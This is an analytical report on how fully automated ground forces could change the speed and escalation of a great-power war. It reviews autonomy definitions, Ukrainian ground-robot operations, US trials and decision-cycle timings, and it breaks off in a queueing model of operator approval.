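# Fully automated ground forces in a great-power war: how autonomy could change the speed and escalation of conventional conflict

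## What a fully automated ground force is, and what escalation means

A fully automated ground force is a land force with no crews in its vehicles and no person approving individual attacks. People still set its aims and decide when to use it. No state has one as of December 2026, but parts of one exist. Ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles, often called UGVs) fight daily in Ukraine, though people mostly drive them and fire their weapons remotely. Some missiles, drones and air-defence guns can already pick their own targets.

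Fully automated ground forces matter mainly because of how they might change a war between nuclear-armed states, such as the United States against Russia or China. If software decides faster than soldiers do, armies might take ground faster, governments might be more willing to fight, and a state that sees its army collapsing within days might resort to nuclear weapons. Each of these steps can be disputed, and some of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different machines.

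### Crew and approval

An army can take the crew out of a vehicle without taking away the person who approves each attack, and it can do the reverse. A remotely operated robot carries nobody, but a person fires every shot. A US Navy ship carries a full crew, but the crew can set its Phalanx gun, a last defence against incoming missiles, to find and shoot at them without further approval.

Official language tends to conflate "unmanned" and "autonomous". The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command whose approved mission, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to lead in "autonomous warfare" by building "unmanned capabilities". Luber and Navas (2025) complain in *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* that many sources make the same mistake with ground vehicles. They define an unmanned vehicle as one with no human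 operator on board, and an autonomous vehicle as one that can also do some or all of its work without direct human input. The definition of autonomous covers driving as well as shooting, so it includes a supply truck that follows a convoy by itself, but autonomous shooting matters more for escalation.

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs how the American military develops and uses such weapons.

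### One gun on one road

Suppose that one night a commander posts a vehicle with a machine gun at the edge of a wood to stop enemy traffic on a road. A truck comes round the bend.

In a crewed vehicle, the gunner sees a truck in a thermal sight, the commander decides it is hostile, and the gunner fires. If the truck is carrying an anti-tank team that shoots first, the crew may die.

Now the army removes the crew and operates the vehicle remotely. An operator some kilometres back watches the same picture over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, makes the same judgement and presses the trigger. This keeps the crew out of danger, but the decision takes at least as long as before, possibly a little longer, and the gun cannot fire if the enemy jams the radio link.

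In the supervised version, software detects the truck, classifies it as hostile, shows it on the operator's screen and opens fire after a few seconds unless the operator cancels the attack.

In the autonomous version, the commander tells the software in advance which stretch of road to cover, until what time, and which types of vehicle to attack. The software can then operate without a communications link. The commander may have made the last human decision six hours before the truck appeared, when nobody knew it was coming.

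The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the Pentagon's categories to the more familiar "loop" terms. A human "in the loop" selects the target, a human "on the loop" can halt an attack that the weapon has begun, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. The directive counts a gun with a human on the loop as an autonomous weapon because no one has to approve the attack. An army could therefore employ hundreds of supervisors and still be fully automated. How useful their veto is depends on how much time they have. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, argues that a person on the loop becomes irrelevant, or even dangerous, once events move faster than people can react. His example is a missile closing on a ship, though, and a truck on a road gives people longer. A supervisor has time to check what one gun is targeting, but probably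 not what thirty are.

The Pentagon has a category between remote operation and supervision called semi-autonomous, in which a person picks the target and software does the aiming, tracking or homing. This category is harder to define when the person picks a group. Under the directive, a weapon that hunts down members of a specific target group, such as "that column of six tanks", is semi-autonomous, while a weapon sent after a class of targets, such as "any tank of this model", is autonomous. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives an example of how quickly this distinction can become unclear in a land battle. A brigade launches drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then look for single tanks that seem to belong to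 the formation, it is hard to say whether a person chose those targets.

Tan also points out that the same machine can count as autonomous or not depending on how its owner uses it. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, yet as of 2023 its operators made the final decision on each attack. Diplomats in Geneva have instead focused on capability. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In a United Nations transcript of the closing talks, the chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The owner's practice is the better test for judging the speed of a war, because a weapon that needs human permission to fire is slow however advanced it is. Capability may matter more for the other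 side's fears, because an enemy can't see whether a weapon is set to require that permission.

### Who still decides

People make decisions in a land war at several levels, and "fully automated" removes only the lower ones.

| Level | A typical decision | Who makes it in a fully automated ground force |
|---|---|---|
| Shot | Fire at this truck, or hold fire | Software |
| Platoon (a few vehicles, or some thirty soldiers) | Which bend to cover, when to move, when to fall back | Mostly software, within limits that a person has set |
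| Campaign | Which river line or city to take, and when to halt | Commanders, perhaps with software advising them |
| Head of government | Whether to fight, for what, and on what terms to stop | People |

The platoon row is the uncertain one because an army could keep a human lieutenant who gives each group of robots its tasks every hour, or it could put the robots in charge of a district for a week. Both arrangements would fit the definition, but the two forces would behave very differently in a crisis.

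In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn similarly separate the decision to start an operation, the process of choosing targets during it, and the use of a particular weapon against a target. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters belongs to the middle stage and is not a weapon. An army could therefore have generals who rely heavily on software while soldiers still fire every shot, or the reverse. Leys expects political leaders to keep the strategic decisions, but he notes that their information and options will come from commanders who already share decisions with computers.

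None of this would break an existing American rule. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the requirement for a human in the loop a myth. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can exercise when they decide where, when and why to send the weapon.

### The decision cycle

The decision cycle is the time from detecting something to acting on it. For the remotely operated gun, this includes the time to send the picture to the operator, identify the truck, ask a superior for permission if necessary, and send the command back to the gun.

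The idea goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist, who described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. He began with the Korean War, where American F-86 pilots beat MiG-15s that could outclimb them. He attributed this partly to the F-86 pilot's better view from the cockpit and ability to switch faster from one manoeuvre to the next. In briefings from the 1970s onward, he applied the idea to armies. A side gets inside the enemy's loop, as soldiers call it, when it goes through the steps faster and keeps changing the situation before the enemy has finished responding to the last change. Eventually the enemy's actions no longer fit what is happening.

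People arguing about robots often overlook two parts of Boyd's account. The first is that speed is relative, so two armies that both automate may cancel each other's advantage and fight a faster war that neither wins. The second is that Boyd put the most weight on orientation, the step in which a pilot or commander interprets what they observe. If a machine misinterprets the scene, deciding in a tenth of a second only makes it act on that error sooner.

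The effect of getting inside an enemy's decision loop also depends on who the enemy is. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), remarks that doing this to a nuclear-armed state is different from doing it to Iraq or Serbia. Iraq's confusion was useful to the United States, but a confused Russian leadership would still hold nuclear weapons.

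### Escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Because one side's view is enough, a state can escalate without knowing it.

Deliberate escalation is the simple case. For example, a government losing a border battle might bomb railway bridges deep in enemy territory, knowing that this widens the war but hoping it will force a halt.

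Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that the other sees as escalatory, without expecting it to be seen that way. Laird imagines NATO using swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, as part of a campaign to drive a Russian force out of the Baltic states. NATO planners would consider this an ordinary step in a conventional war, but Moscow might see it as the start of an attack on the networks its nuclear forces rely on.

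Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. For example, a robot guarding a border road might mistake a police van across the border for a rocket launcher and destroy it. The Pentagon directive's term for this is an "unintended engagement". Its stated goal is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, since the only way to eliminate it would be never to attack anything.

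Autonomous weapons make it harder to distinguish inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation. Suppose the robot hits a real rocket launcher, as its instructions allow, on a night when the government badly wanted to avoid fighting. Someone wrote the instructions and chose to deploy the robot, but no one chose that attack on that night. By the definition above this is an accident, even though no part of the robot failed and better testing would not have prevented the attack.

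Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis would gain by striking first. Laird, following his RAND colleague Forrest Morgan, uses the term a little more broadly, for how well mutual deterrence holds up in a confrontation. If two robot armies face each other and whichever fires first would knock out the other's control stations, each government has reason to strike first and to fear that the other will. Crisis stability is then poor, even if both governments want peace.

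A fait accompli is a quick seizure of territory that leaves the other side to choose between accepting it and starting a larger war. Russia did this in Crimea in 2014. Argentina tried it in the Falkland Islands in 1982, but Britain went to war to retake them. The nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict at which a state would use nuclear weapons. Governments describe theirs in deliberately vague terms, so an attacker has to guess where it lies, with less time to do so if its forces are moving fast.

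### Why land is different

Most writing on autonomous weapons is about aircraft, missiles or ships, and its conclusions don't fully apply to ground forces. Ground forces take territory and stay on it, whereas aircraft and ships destroy things and leave. This is why a fait accompli nearly always requires ground forces, and why their movements are so politically sensitive. A drone that strays over a border can turn around, but a column of robots sitting in a border town is an occupation, and remains one after the shooting stops.

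Holding ground is also hard for machines. An army holding a town has to check vehicles, search cellars, accept surrenders and tell farmers from scouts. Leys lists recognition problems in rising order of difficulty: telling a tank from a minivan, an enemy tank from a friendly one, and a soldier with a weapon from a journalist with a camera or a soldier trying to surrender. He cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who expects autonomous weapons to appear first in submarine hunting and air-to-air combat, where there are few civilians.

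Ground vehicles can face many more obstacles than aircraft or ships on open water, including ditches, wire, mud, rubble and mines. Hills and buildings also block both their view and their radio signals. Luber and Navas report that self-driving software has matured on roads but that driving across rough terrain remains harder, although vehicles can now avoid obstacles and find their way without satellite navigation. Blocked radio signals make remote operation unreliable, which gives armies a reason to let the vehicles make decisions themselves.

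The difficulty of the problem depends a good deal on the place. Along a static front that civilians have fled, "attack any vehicle on this road" is a crude but workable instruction. Armies have for generations used land mines, which kill without anyone's approval and which the Pentagon directive leaves out of its scope. But an army that wants to win a war quickly has to advance, and the problem is harder when it advances through inhabited suburbs.

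### The chain of causes

The worry about automated land war is a chain of claims, and the links differ in strength:

1. Removing crews and the people who approve attacks shortens the decision cycle. This fails if most of the delay lies elsewhere, for instance in driving, refuelling or working out what a sensor has seen.
2. Shorter decisions produce faster advances and shorter campaigns. This fails if automation helps the defender as much as the attacker, or if supply sets the pace.
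3. With few soldiers at risk and a quick victory in prospect, leaders become readier to start a war. This fails if they fear the enemy's response more than they fear their own casualties.
4. Once opposing machines are in contact, they escalate a clash that no one ordered them to escalate. This fails if people set tight limits beforehand and the limits hold.
5. A state that is losing fast, or that thinks its nuclear forces are under attack, comes under pressure to use nuclear weapons. This fails if its leaders still have time, and reason, to stop short.

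Laird argued in a 2020 commentary that fear of attack at machine speed leaves less time for decisions and tempts each side to strike first. Once war has begun, he argued, fear of losing at machine speed tempts the losing side to escalate, possibly as far as nuclear use. He was writing about autonomous weapons in general, thinking mainly of swarms, and had no war between such forces to test his argument against.

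The links don't all depend on one another. The fourth doesn't depend on the second, because machines could clash by accident on a border where no one is advancing. The third could hold even if robot armies were slow, because a government might accept a long war that kills few of its own people. The fifth depends on the second more than the others do. If ground robots can't take territory faster than soldiers, a nuclear-armed defender has about as long to think as it would if soldiers were attacking, unless the attack also threatens its nuclear forces.

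## Ground robots in combat and in trials up to 2026

Nearly all the combat evidence on ground robots comes from Ukraine, which adopted them because it was running out of infantry. Early in 2026, frontline units often had only 50% to 60% of their authorised soldiers, and some had 30%, as Livingstone reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026). In some sectors, no more than twelve people held five to ten kilometres of front. A robot can bring them ammunition while its driver sits in a bunker, so nobody has to carry it on foot under enemy drones. Delivering supplies doesn't require the robot to choose targets. Ukraine has had a more pressing reason to take people out of vehicles than out of the decision to fire, which helps explain why its robots are numerous and mostly remotely operated.

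### The first uncrewed assaults

In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village in the Kharkiv region, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones. FPV ("first-person view") drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually straight into the target. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, writes that some of the ground robots kept watch, some cleared mines and some fired machine guns. He does not count the attack as fully autonomous, because the vehicles needed human operators, who did the driving and the shooting. He mentions no decision that software made alone.

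Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine fields army of robots as Russia falls back on horses* credits Ukraine's Third Army Corps with the "world's first fully unmanned assault" in July 2025. FPV drones broke open Russian fortifications, then ground robots carrying explosives drove in, and no Ukrainian infantry entered the battlefield. In another case, Russian soldiers who had survived an attack surrendered to the drones, and the operators escorted them remotely to Ukrainian lines.

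The claim to be first seems to conflict with the Lyptsi attack seven months earlier, unless infantry also went forward there. The new element seems to be the taking of prisoners. People were watching through the cameras, so the machines didn't have to recognise the surrender themselves.

### A position held for 45 days

The Third Army Corps later used a single armed robot to hold a frontline position for 45 consecutive days in place of infantry. The robot, built by the company DevDroid, carried a 12.7 mm Browning heavy machine gun and a thermal camera. According to Euromaidan Press, an operator under cover used it to stop Russian movement and repel assaults, including at night, without a Ukrainian casualty. The operator drove the robot, looked for targets and fired the gun.

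*'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes the position as held "two days at a time" over the month and a half. Robots of this kind go back for fresh batteries and ammunition, and technicians in small workshops near the front repair their tracks and sensors within hours. Aerial drones scout for them and relay their radio signals. Holding the position therefore still required a fair number of people, though none had to be in the trench.

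The robot held ground only in the sense that it made the ground deadly to cross, which would not be enough in an inhabited town. Euromaidan Press, which produced its account with a military blogger, does not say how many attacks the robot faced or how large they were, so it's hard to judge how severe the test was.

### 25,000 missions a month

Ukraine uses most of its ground robots for transport. The Defence Ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026, 11,028 in April and 25,143 in August, or about 810 a day in August. The total from January through August was 111,377. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* attributes part of the growth to government purchases of more robots.

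Most of these missions delivered ammunition, food and water or brought back the wounded. Robots also lay and clear mines. UNITED24 Media reports only "dozens" of assault missions, and it describes a robot with a gun turret as a remotely operated assault unit. Even a hundred assaults in those eight months would be less than one in a thousand missions. The ministry's mission counts don't show how many robots came back.

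Ground robot assaults in mid-2026 were small. In May, Ukraine's 100th Mechanized Brigade used three robots against a Russian position. One drew the defenders' attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter. That summer, five Russian soldiers slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hid in buildings north of the town of Dobropillya. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns.

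The Dobropillya attack depended on a satellite link. Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink terminals let operators keep contact with ground robots for much longer than ordinary radio does. Russia lost its military use of Starlink in February 2026 and is working with China on cheaper ways to block it. Tollast expects Ukraine to respond by working on full autonomy and thinks it will probably succeed at scale. Noone is more cautious about the timing because even drones with the latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned-up ground between the lines.

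### Operation Vivaldi

In September 2026, Ukraine revealed Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive led by the Third Army Corps around Lyman, a city in the Donetsk region that Russian forces were trying to take. Ryan judges that the operation disrupted and probably stopped a Russian plan to encircle the Fortress Belt, a chain of fortified Ukrainian cities.

Reports of the area regained differ mainly because they have different dates. A September report that Ryan cites gave 125 square kilometres. On 30 September the Ukrainian presidential office gave 176 for the first three phases, and on 14 October the corps added 101 for a fourth, bringing the total to 277 square kilometres and 16 settlements (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify Ukrainian accounts of the fighting, although open-source analysts had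 recorded changes in territory. Ukraine appears to have kept at least part of the ground. On 30 November its General Staff reported that troops had consolidated there and that the 66th Mechanized Brigade had set up a stable line of defence (Вакаренко, *Генштаб розповів про успіхи українських військових на Лиманському та Куп’янському напрямках*, 2026).

Andrii Kupriianov, a battalion commander in the 125th Heavy Mechanized Brigade, estimated in comments to the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske on 13 November that ground robots were handling about 80% of the corps' frontline logistics, including moving ammunition, food and wounded soldiers. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of strike robots called NC13, also gives 80% for logistics and adds 90% for evacuating the wounded. The two officers may be drawing on the same internal count or repeating the same round number. Neither officer's figures come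 with a definition, so the 80% could be a share of trips or of tonnage.

24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) reports Zinkevych's figures, along with a claim that machines replaced about 6,000 infantry on the most dangerous parts of the front. That claim is harder to accept, because a robot that makes a supply run frees the soldiers who would have carried the load but can't do everything else those soldiers do.

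Sources disagree about how much robots contributed to the advance. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) stresses that after robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, infantry still had to ride in on armoured trucks and hold the ground. According to *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, put more weight on Ukraine's advantage in aerial drones. Ukrainian armoured vehicles had reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, which the institute took as a sign of that advantage. An earlier article, *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots* (Zoria, 2026), gives the credit to reconnaissance units that located Russian command posts so that the corps could strike them.

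These explanations fit together fairly well, because slow robots and trucks would have had a better chance of getting through if Ukraine had first disrupted the Russian commanders and drone crews. But the protection was uneven. A Ukrainian soldier whom Terajima interviewed for *How Ukraine outmaneuvered Russian troops in Operation Vivaldi* (2026) had crossed a minefield and a river under artillery fire when a swarm of FPV drones began chasing him. Vivaldi was an attack by soldiers with many robots. Christopher Tuck of King's College London called it a local operational success and not a decisive change in the war.

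Operators ran many of the drones and other uncrewed systems through Starshield, the military version of Starlink, according to Reuters reporting cited by EconoTimes. UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi Had a Secret Weapon* reports that heavy drones also carried small ground robots up to ten kilometres behind Russian lines, a tactic called "Griffin". Kupriianov described one such robot that was loaded with explosives.

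Ukraine claims to be the first in the world to air-drop ground robots, according to the title of Радіо Свобода's *Провал РФ біля Лиману. ЗСУ «першими у світі розпочали десантування НРК»*. The claim does not concern autonomy. Ukrainian forces also dropped an armed robot on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, in July, with unclear results.

24 Канал writes that after landing, the robots move "autonomously" towards their assigned targets. If software was driving, this was the most automated part of the operation. But the word could mean only that the robot had left its carrier, and according to the same article, ground robots still need artificial intelligence to cope with jamming. Either way, people had picked the targets before the robot took off.

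### Twenty-eight armed robots near Lyman

On 6 November 2026, Ukrainian media described an assault by 28 ground robots near the Chornyi Zherebets river in the Lyman area. The Third Army Corps sent them against units of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division with no infantry alongside. 24 Канал lists three types:

- Eighteen robots each carried a pair of AT4 anti-tank launchers for use against light fortifications and vehicles. An AT4 fires once, so these robots had 36 shots among them.
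- Two heavier robots carried Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, which reach about 2,200 metres, to keep the defenders' heads down.
- Eight carried explosives, for operators to detonate in the Russian trenches.

This is a recognisable infantry plan with machines in each role. Two weapons give covering fire, a larger group attacks strongpoints and the last group clears the trench. Operators controlled the robots remotely, and none of the accounts mentions software choosing a target.

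Ukraine's attack on Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers failed. Russian sources say they stopped the robots with munitions dropped from the air and large numbers of FPV drones. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, concedes that "the Russian drones won this time" but thinks the next 28 might get through because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

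Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* traces the count, the weapons and the outcome to Russian Telegram channels, so the numbers may be unreliable. The defenders had a good view of the attack, but after beating it they also had a reason to exaggerate its size. It is unclear how many robots they destroyed, or whether Ukraine first tried to clear the sky of Russian drones.

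24 Канал's title calls this the first assault in history using only robots, but the article also describes the earlier three-robot attack in May. Axe elsewhere calls the assault a "record", which fits better. Whether it was a record depends on how one counts the robots at Lyptsi, because Ryan's figure of "dozens" includes both ground robots and aerial drones.

If the reports are roughly right, the assault shows that operators can bring a platoon of armed robots to the front line at once. It also suggests that removing the crew does little to help a vehicle survive, since an FPV drone can hit a robot in the open just as it can hit a truck. Self-driving software would have helped against jamming, which 24 Канал considers the main obstacle to larger attacks, but it would not have stopped the drones. The main advantage for Ukraine was that it lost no infantry in the defeat, so it could try again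 as soon as it had more robots.

### Four self-driving vehicles at Fort Knox

In American trials, software does much more of the driving, but the enemy is simulated. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called RACER in 2021 to develop driving software that could run on any ground vehicle with suitable sensors. The vehicles cross rough country without satellite navigation or prepared maps, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026). In October 2025, Army engineers paired a RACER vehicle with a rocket that throws a line of explosives across a minefield to blast a path. A month later, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise in California sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Stuart Young, who managed the programme, said retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks.

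On 15 October 2026, DARPA tested four of these vehicles as a team at Fort Knox, Kentucky. US European Command had asked whether robots could go ahead of American troops and find the enemy, and the terrain there resembles parts of Europe. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, and 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026) describe the sequence:

1. An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the team to investigate.
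2. One vehicle drove itself up a hill while the other three waited.
3. Halfway up, its software detected a possible target. The vehicle stopped and waited for instructions.
4. Two more vehicles drove forward to support it.
5. A person ordered the attack, and a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards (270 metres) away.

The lead vehicle also carried a small drone, which the operator could have used to inspect the target or attack it.

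In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, DARPA's Jason Gregory says the robots do all the moving and detecting, but the operator "has to approve any type of engagement". The vehicles therefore did not meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons.

According to 商傳媒, this trial was the first attempt to connect satellite images to a tactical operation on the ground. That is a narrower achievement than the "hunting" in the headlines. None of the three accounts mentions an enemy who jammed the vehicles or shot back. None gives the time from detection to the order to fire either, and without it one can't judge whether such a team shortens the decision cycle. DARPA planned more tests for December to collect soldiers' opinions.

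### American, Russian and Chinese programmes

The US Army is running many trials of ground robots but has few in regular units. Its largest effort was the Robotic Combat Vehicle, meant to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks, ideally with one operator controlling several robots. Luber and Navas report that the Army chose a design by the company Textron in March 2025 and paused the programme two months later, calling it expensive and too focused on hardware. One of the few autonomous vehicles in production at that time was the Marine Corps' uncrewed truck that carries anti-ship missiles.

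The Army has since spread its money over more limited tasks. In July 2026 it picked four companies to build robots that breach minefields and obstacles, and it plans to assess them in early 2027. In August it picked six more for robots that carry supplies to infantry and bring back casualties, as John reported in *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (2026). On 1 October, the acting Army secretary ordered the Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Its priorities include autonomous combat vehicles and artillery, which the Army wants to field by fiscal 2028, according to Oliverio in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). The fate of the Robotic Combat Vehicle is a reason not to assume the Army will meet that goal.

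Army exercises have started to resemble the Ukrainian attacks. In spring 2026, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division stood back while drones and ground robots attacked mock defences in Louisiana, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A DefenseScoop photograph from the same training centre shows one of the division's robots with a machine gun that a soldier fires remotely. At Fort Bragg in August, the Army tested autonomous trucks, breaching robots and drone swarms together. It also tested an anti-drone turret there, with a person authorising its shots.

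The closest the U.S. Army has come to an autonomous weapon on a ground vehicle is Golden Shield, which is also a defence against drones. It links sensors and weapons on different vehicles. The Army's *1st Cavalry Division tests 'Golden Shield' counter-drone system* describes a test in which a sensor on one vehicle detected and classified a hostile drone, then sent an autonomous weapon on another vehicle an "engagement command" to destroy it. A soldier may have been able to intervene, but the software covered every step from detection to attack. Like the targets of the Navy's Phalanx gun, the drones are fast, leave little time to respond and have nobody on board.

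The U.S. Army also wants to use unarmed robots to speed up attacks. Its *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) lists as one aim that drones and ground robots identify targets and send the data to the artillery's command system for "immediate prosecution". This could shorten the decision cycle even if every gun still had a crew.

Russia uses ground robots for many of the same jobs as Ukraine, mostly supply and evacuation. It has also packed old tanks with explosives and driven them at Ukrainian lines by remote control. Its more ambitious designs have done badly. The Uran-9, an armed robot about the size of a small tank, went to Syria in 2018, where operators repeatedly lost contact with it. In March 2024, before the Lyptsi attack, Russian troops sent small tracked robots with grenade launchers towards the village of Berdychi, near Avdiivka. Ukrainian FPV drones destroyed them, much as in the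 November 2026 assault but with the sides reversed. Luber and Navas describe Russia's path as one from "Uran-9 failures" to "tactical adaptation". Russian operators have since lost Starlink and have a weaker link to their robots, so Russia has at least as much reason as Ukraine to want robots that can operate without a link.

China is the hardest to assess because it has not used ground robots in a war and so has no equivalent of Ukraine's monthly mission counts. It displayed armed reconnaissance robots, mine-clearing robots and robots that carry supplies for infantry at its military parade in September 2025, and its soldiers have exercised with four-legged robots carrying rifles. Parades and staged exercises reveal very little about whether the machines drive themselves over broken ground or who approves their shots. China has the industry to build such vehicles in very large numbers, so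 its programme could matter a great deal for a war over Taiwan.

### What is remote and what is autonomous today

| Task | Status in December 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying supplies and the wounded | Mostly remotely operated | Daily use in Ukraine |
| Driving across country | Autonomous in trials, mostly remotely operated in war | RACER vehicles; Ukraine |
| Finding targets on the ground | Partly automated: software detects, a person judges | Fort Knox |
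| Attacking from a ground robot | Remotely operated | Ukraine |
| Holding a position | Remotely operated, with frequent servicing | Ukraine |
| Shooting down drones from a vehicle | Autonomous in at least one test | Golden Shield |
| Clearing buildings and dealing with civilians | Soldiers | Everywhere |

Autonomy has gone further in the air. Noone reports that both sides in Ukraine increasingly use fully autonomous aerial drones.

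No army is known to have combined cross-country driving, target finding and attack without human approval in one autonomous ground vehicle. The technical change needed may be small. The Fort Knox vehicles waited for an order because DARPA designed the trial that way, and an army in a desperate war could remove that step. It would then rely on the software to tell an enemy truck from a farmer's while under fire, which no public trial has tested.

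## How removing crews and operators shortens decisions

The vehicles at Fort Knox found a possible target, stopped and waited for a person. The time an army would save by removing that wait depends on what else has to happen before a weapon fires and how many other machines need the same person's attention. With one vehicle and a good link, the saving is probably a few seconds. With many robots per operator, it can be minutes, and a robot that has lost its link may wait for as long as the enemy keeps jamming.

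### One engagement, step by step

Take again the gun at the edge of a wood, watching a road at night. When a truck appears, the engagement has six steps.

| Step | With a crew | With a remote operator | With no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew watches from cover | Robot can sit further forward, so it may see the truck sooner | Same as remote |
| Identify | Gunner and commander judge | Operator judges from the camera picture | Software judges alone |
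| Transmit | Nothing to send, if the crew may fire on its own authority | Picture goes out, command comes back | Nothing to send before the shot |
| Approve | Seconds, or longer if a superior must agree | The same, plus any wait for a busy operator | No wait: a commander set the limits earlier |
| Fire | Seconds | Seconds | Seconds |
| Assess | Crew looks | Operator looks, while other requests wait | Software decides whether to shoot again |

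Removing the crew barely shortens the decision itself, but it removes some caution. People who might die stay behind cover and stop to look before they cross open ground. *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* (Wallace and Mills, 2021) describes the US Army's idea of sending robots and drones ahead of the soldiers, so that first contact happens well beyond the firing range of crewed vehicles. The army then learns about the enemy earlier, which may be worth more than shooting sooner.

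Remote operation adds transmission delay and requires many people. Breaking Defense reported that the Army's experimental robots needed two operators each. In a demonstration it described at Fort Irwin, California, five soldiers rode in a vehicle behind two robots. One soldier drove, and the other four worked in pairs, with each pair running one robot. They had to stay close enough to keep radio contact. The Army had moved the crews back a short distance without reducing their number.

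The transmission and approval steps disappear only when the army stops approving individual attacks. The other steps remain in some form. A few delays do not depend on who decides, such as the flight time of a shell, which is most of a minute when it is fired from fifteen kilometres away.

### What the Army has timed

The best-known timings come from US Army exercises. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a decision to strike a target used to take up to 20 minutes, while staff made sure that aircraft and soldiers were out of the way and the weapon was ready. Major Walt Ange of the 4th Infantry Division said it now takes seconds. The division was testing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which combines data the Army used to keep in separate systems for artillery, airspace and supply.

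The Army had cut most of the 20 minutes, but people still approved the shots. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes how a fire mission worked in the division's exercise that May. A forward observer, the soldier who spots targets for the artillery, reported through a networked device. Software sorted the report and passed it to the artillery's system, and an officer sent the mission to the guns.

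Army officials claimed a similar cut, from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, at the Project Convergence desert exercise in 2020. According to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020), the figure depended on network quality and how many hops the data had to make. Janes reported a series of misfires at the same exercise, after which people asked whether the network was a single point of failure.

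Automation saved much more time earlier in the process. Matei and Reed (2025) write in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that turning satellite images into strike recommendations once took 12 hours but takes less than a minute with the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting software.

These intervals begin and end at different events, so they shouldn't be added up, and none of them comes from a war against an enemy who was jamming and shooting back. But in each case, most of the time saved came from moving and sorting data faster. This counts against the simple version of the argument's first step, that armies become fast by removing people.

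Faster data handling does, however, make human approval a larger share of the time a decision takes. Suppose coordination takes 20 minutes and an operator's approval takes another 20 seconds. Removing the approval would save less than 2% of the total. If software cuts coordination to 20 seconds, the same approval takes up half of the total. A commander who wants still faster decisions will then look at the operator's approval, even though it takes no longer than before.

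Seconds also matter when two armoured vehicles meet at a street corner, because the one that shoots first usually survives. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre expects armies to automate in those situations, where even a split-second lead makes a vehicle much more likely to survive. A remotely operated robot is at the greatest disadvantage because it has to wait for a human and also has a link delay that a crewed tank avoids.

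### One operator, many robots

The pressure to drop approval is stronger when an operator has more than one robot. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds on average to approve an attack, or three a minute. Requests arrive at random, the approval times vary at random, and the operator deals with requests in order. Queueing theory then gives a simple formula for the mean time between sending a request and getting the answer, with both rates per minute:

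mean time in minutes = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is 3. Suppose also that each robot finds a target every five minutes and keeps reporting new ones while it waits for answers.

| Robots | Requests per minute | Operator busy | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 12 | 2.4 | 80% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 14 | 2.8 | 93% | 5 minutes |
| 15 | 3.0 | 100% | Grows without limit |

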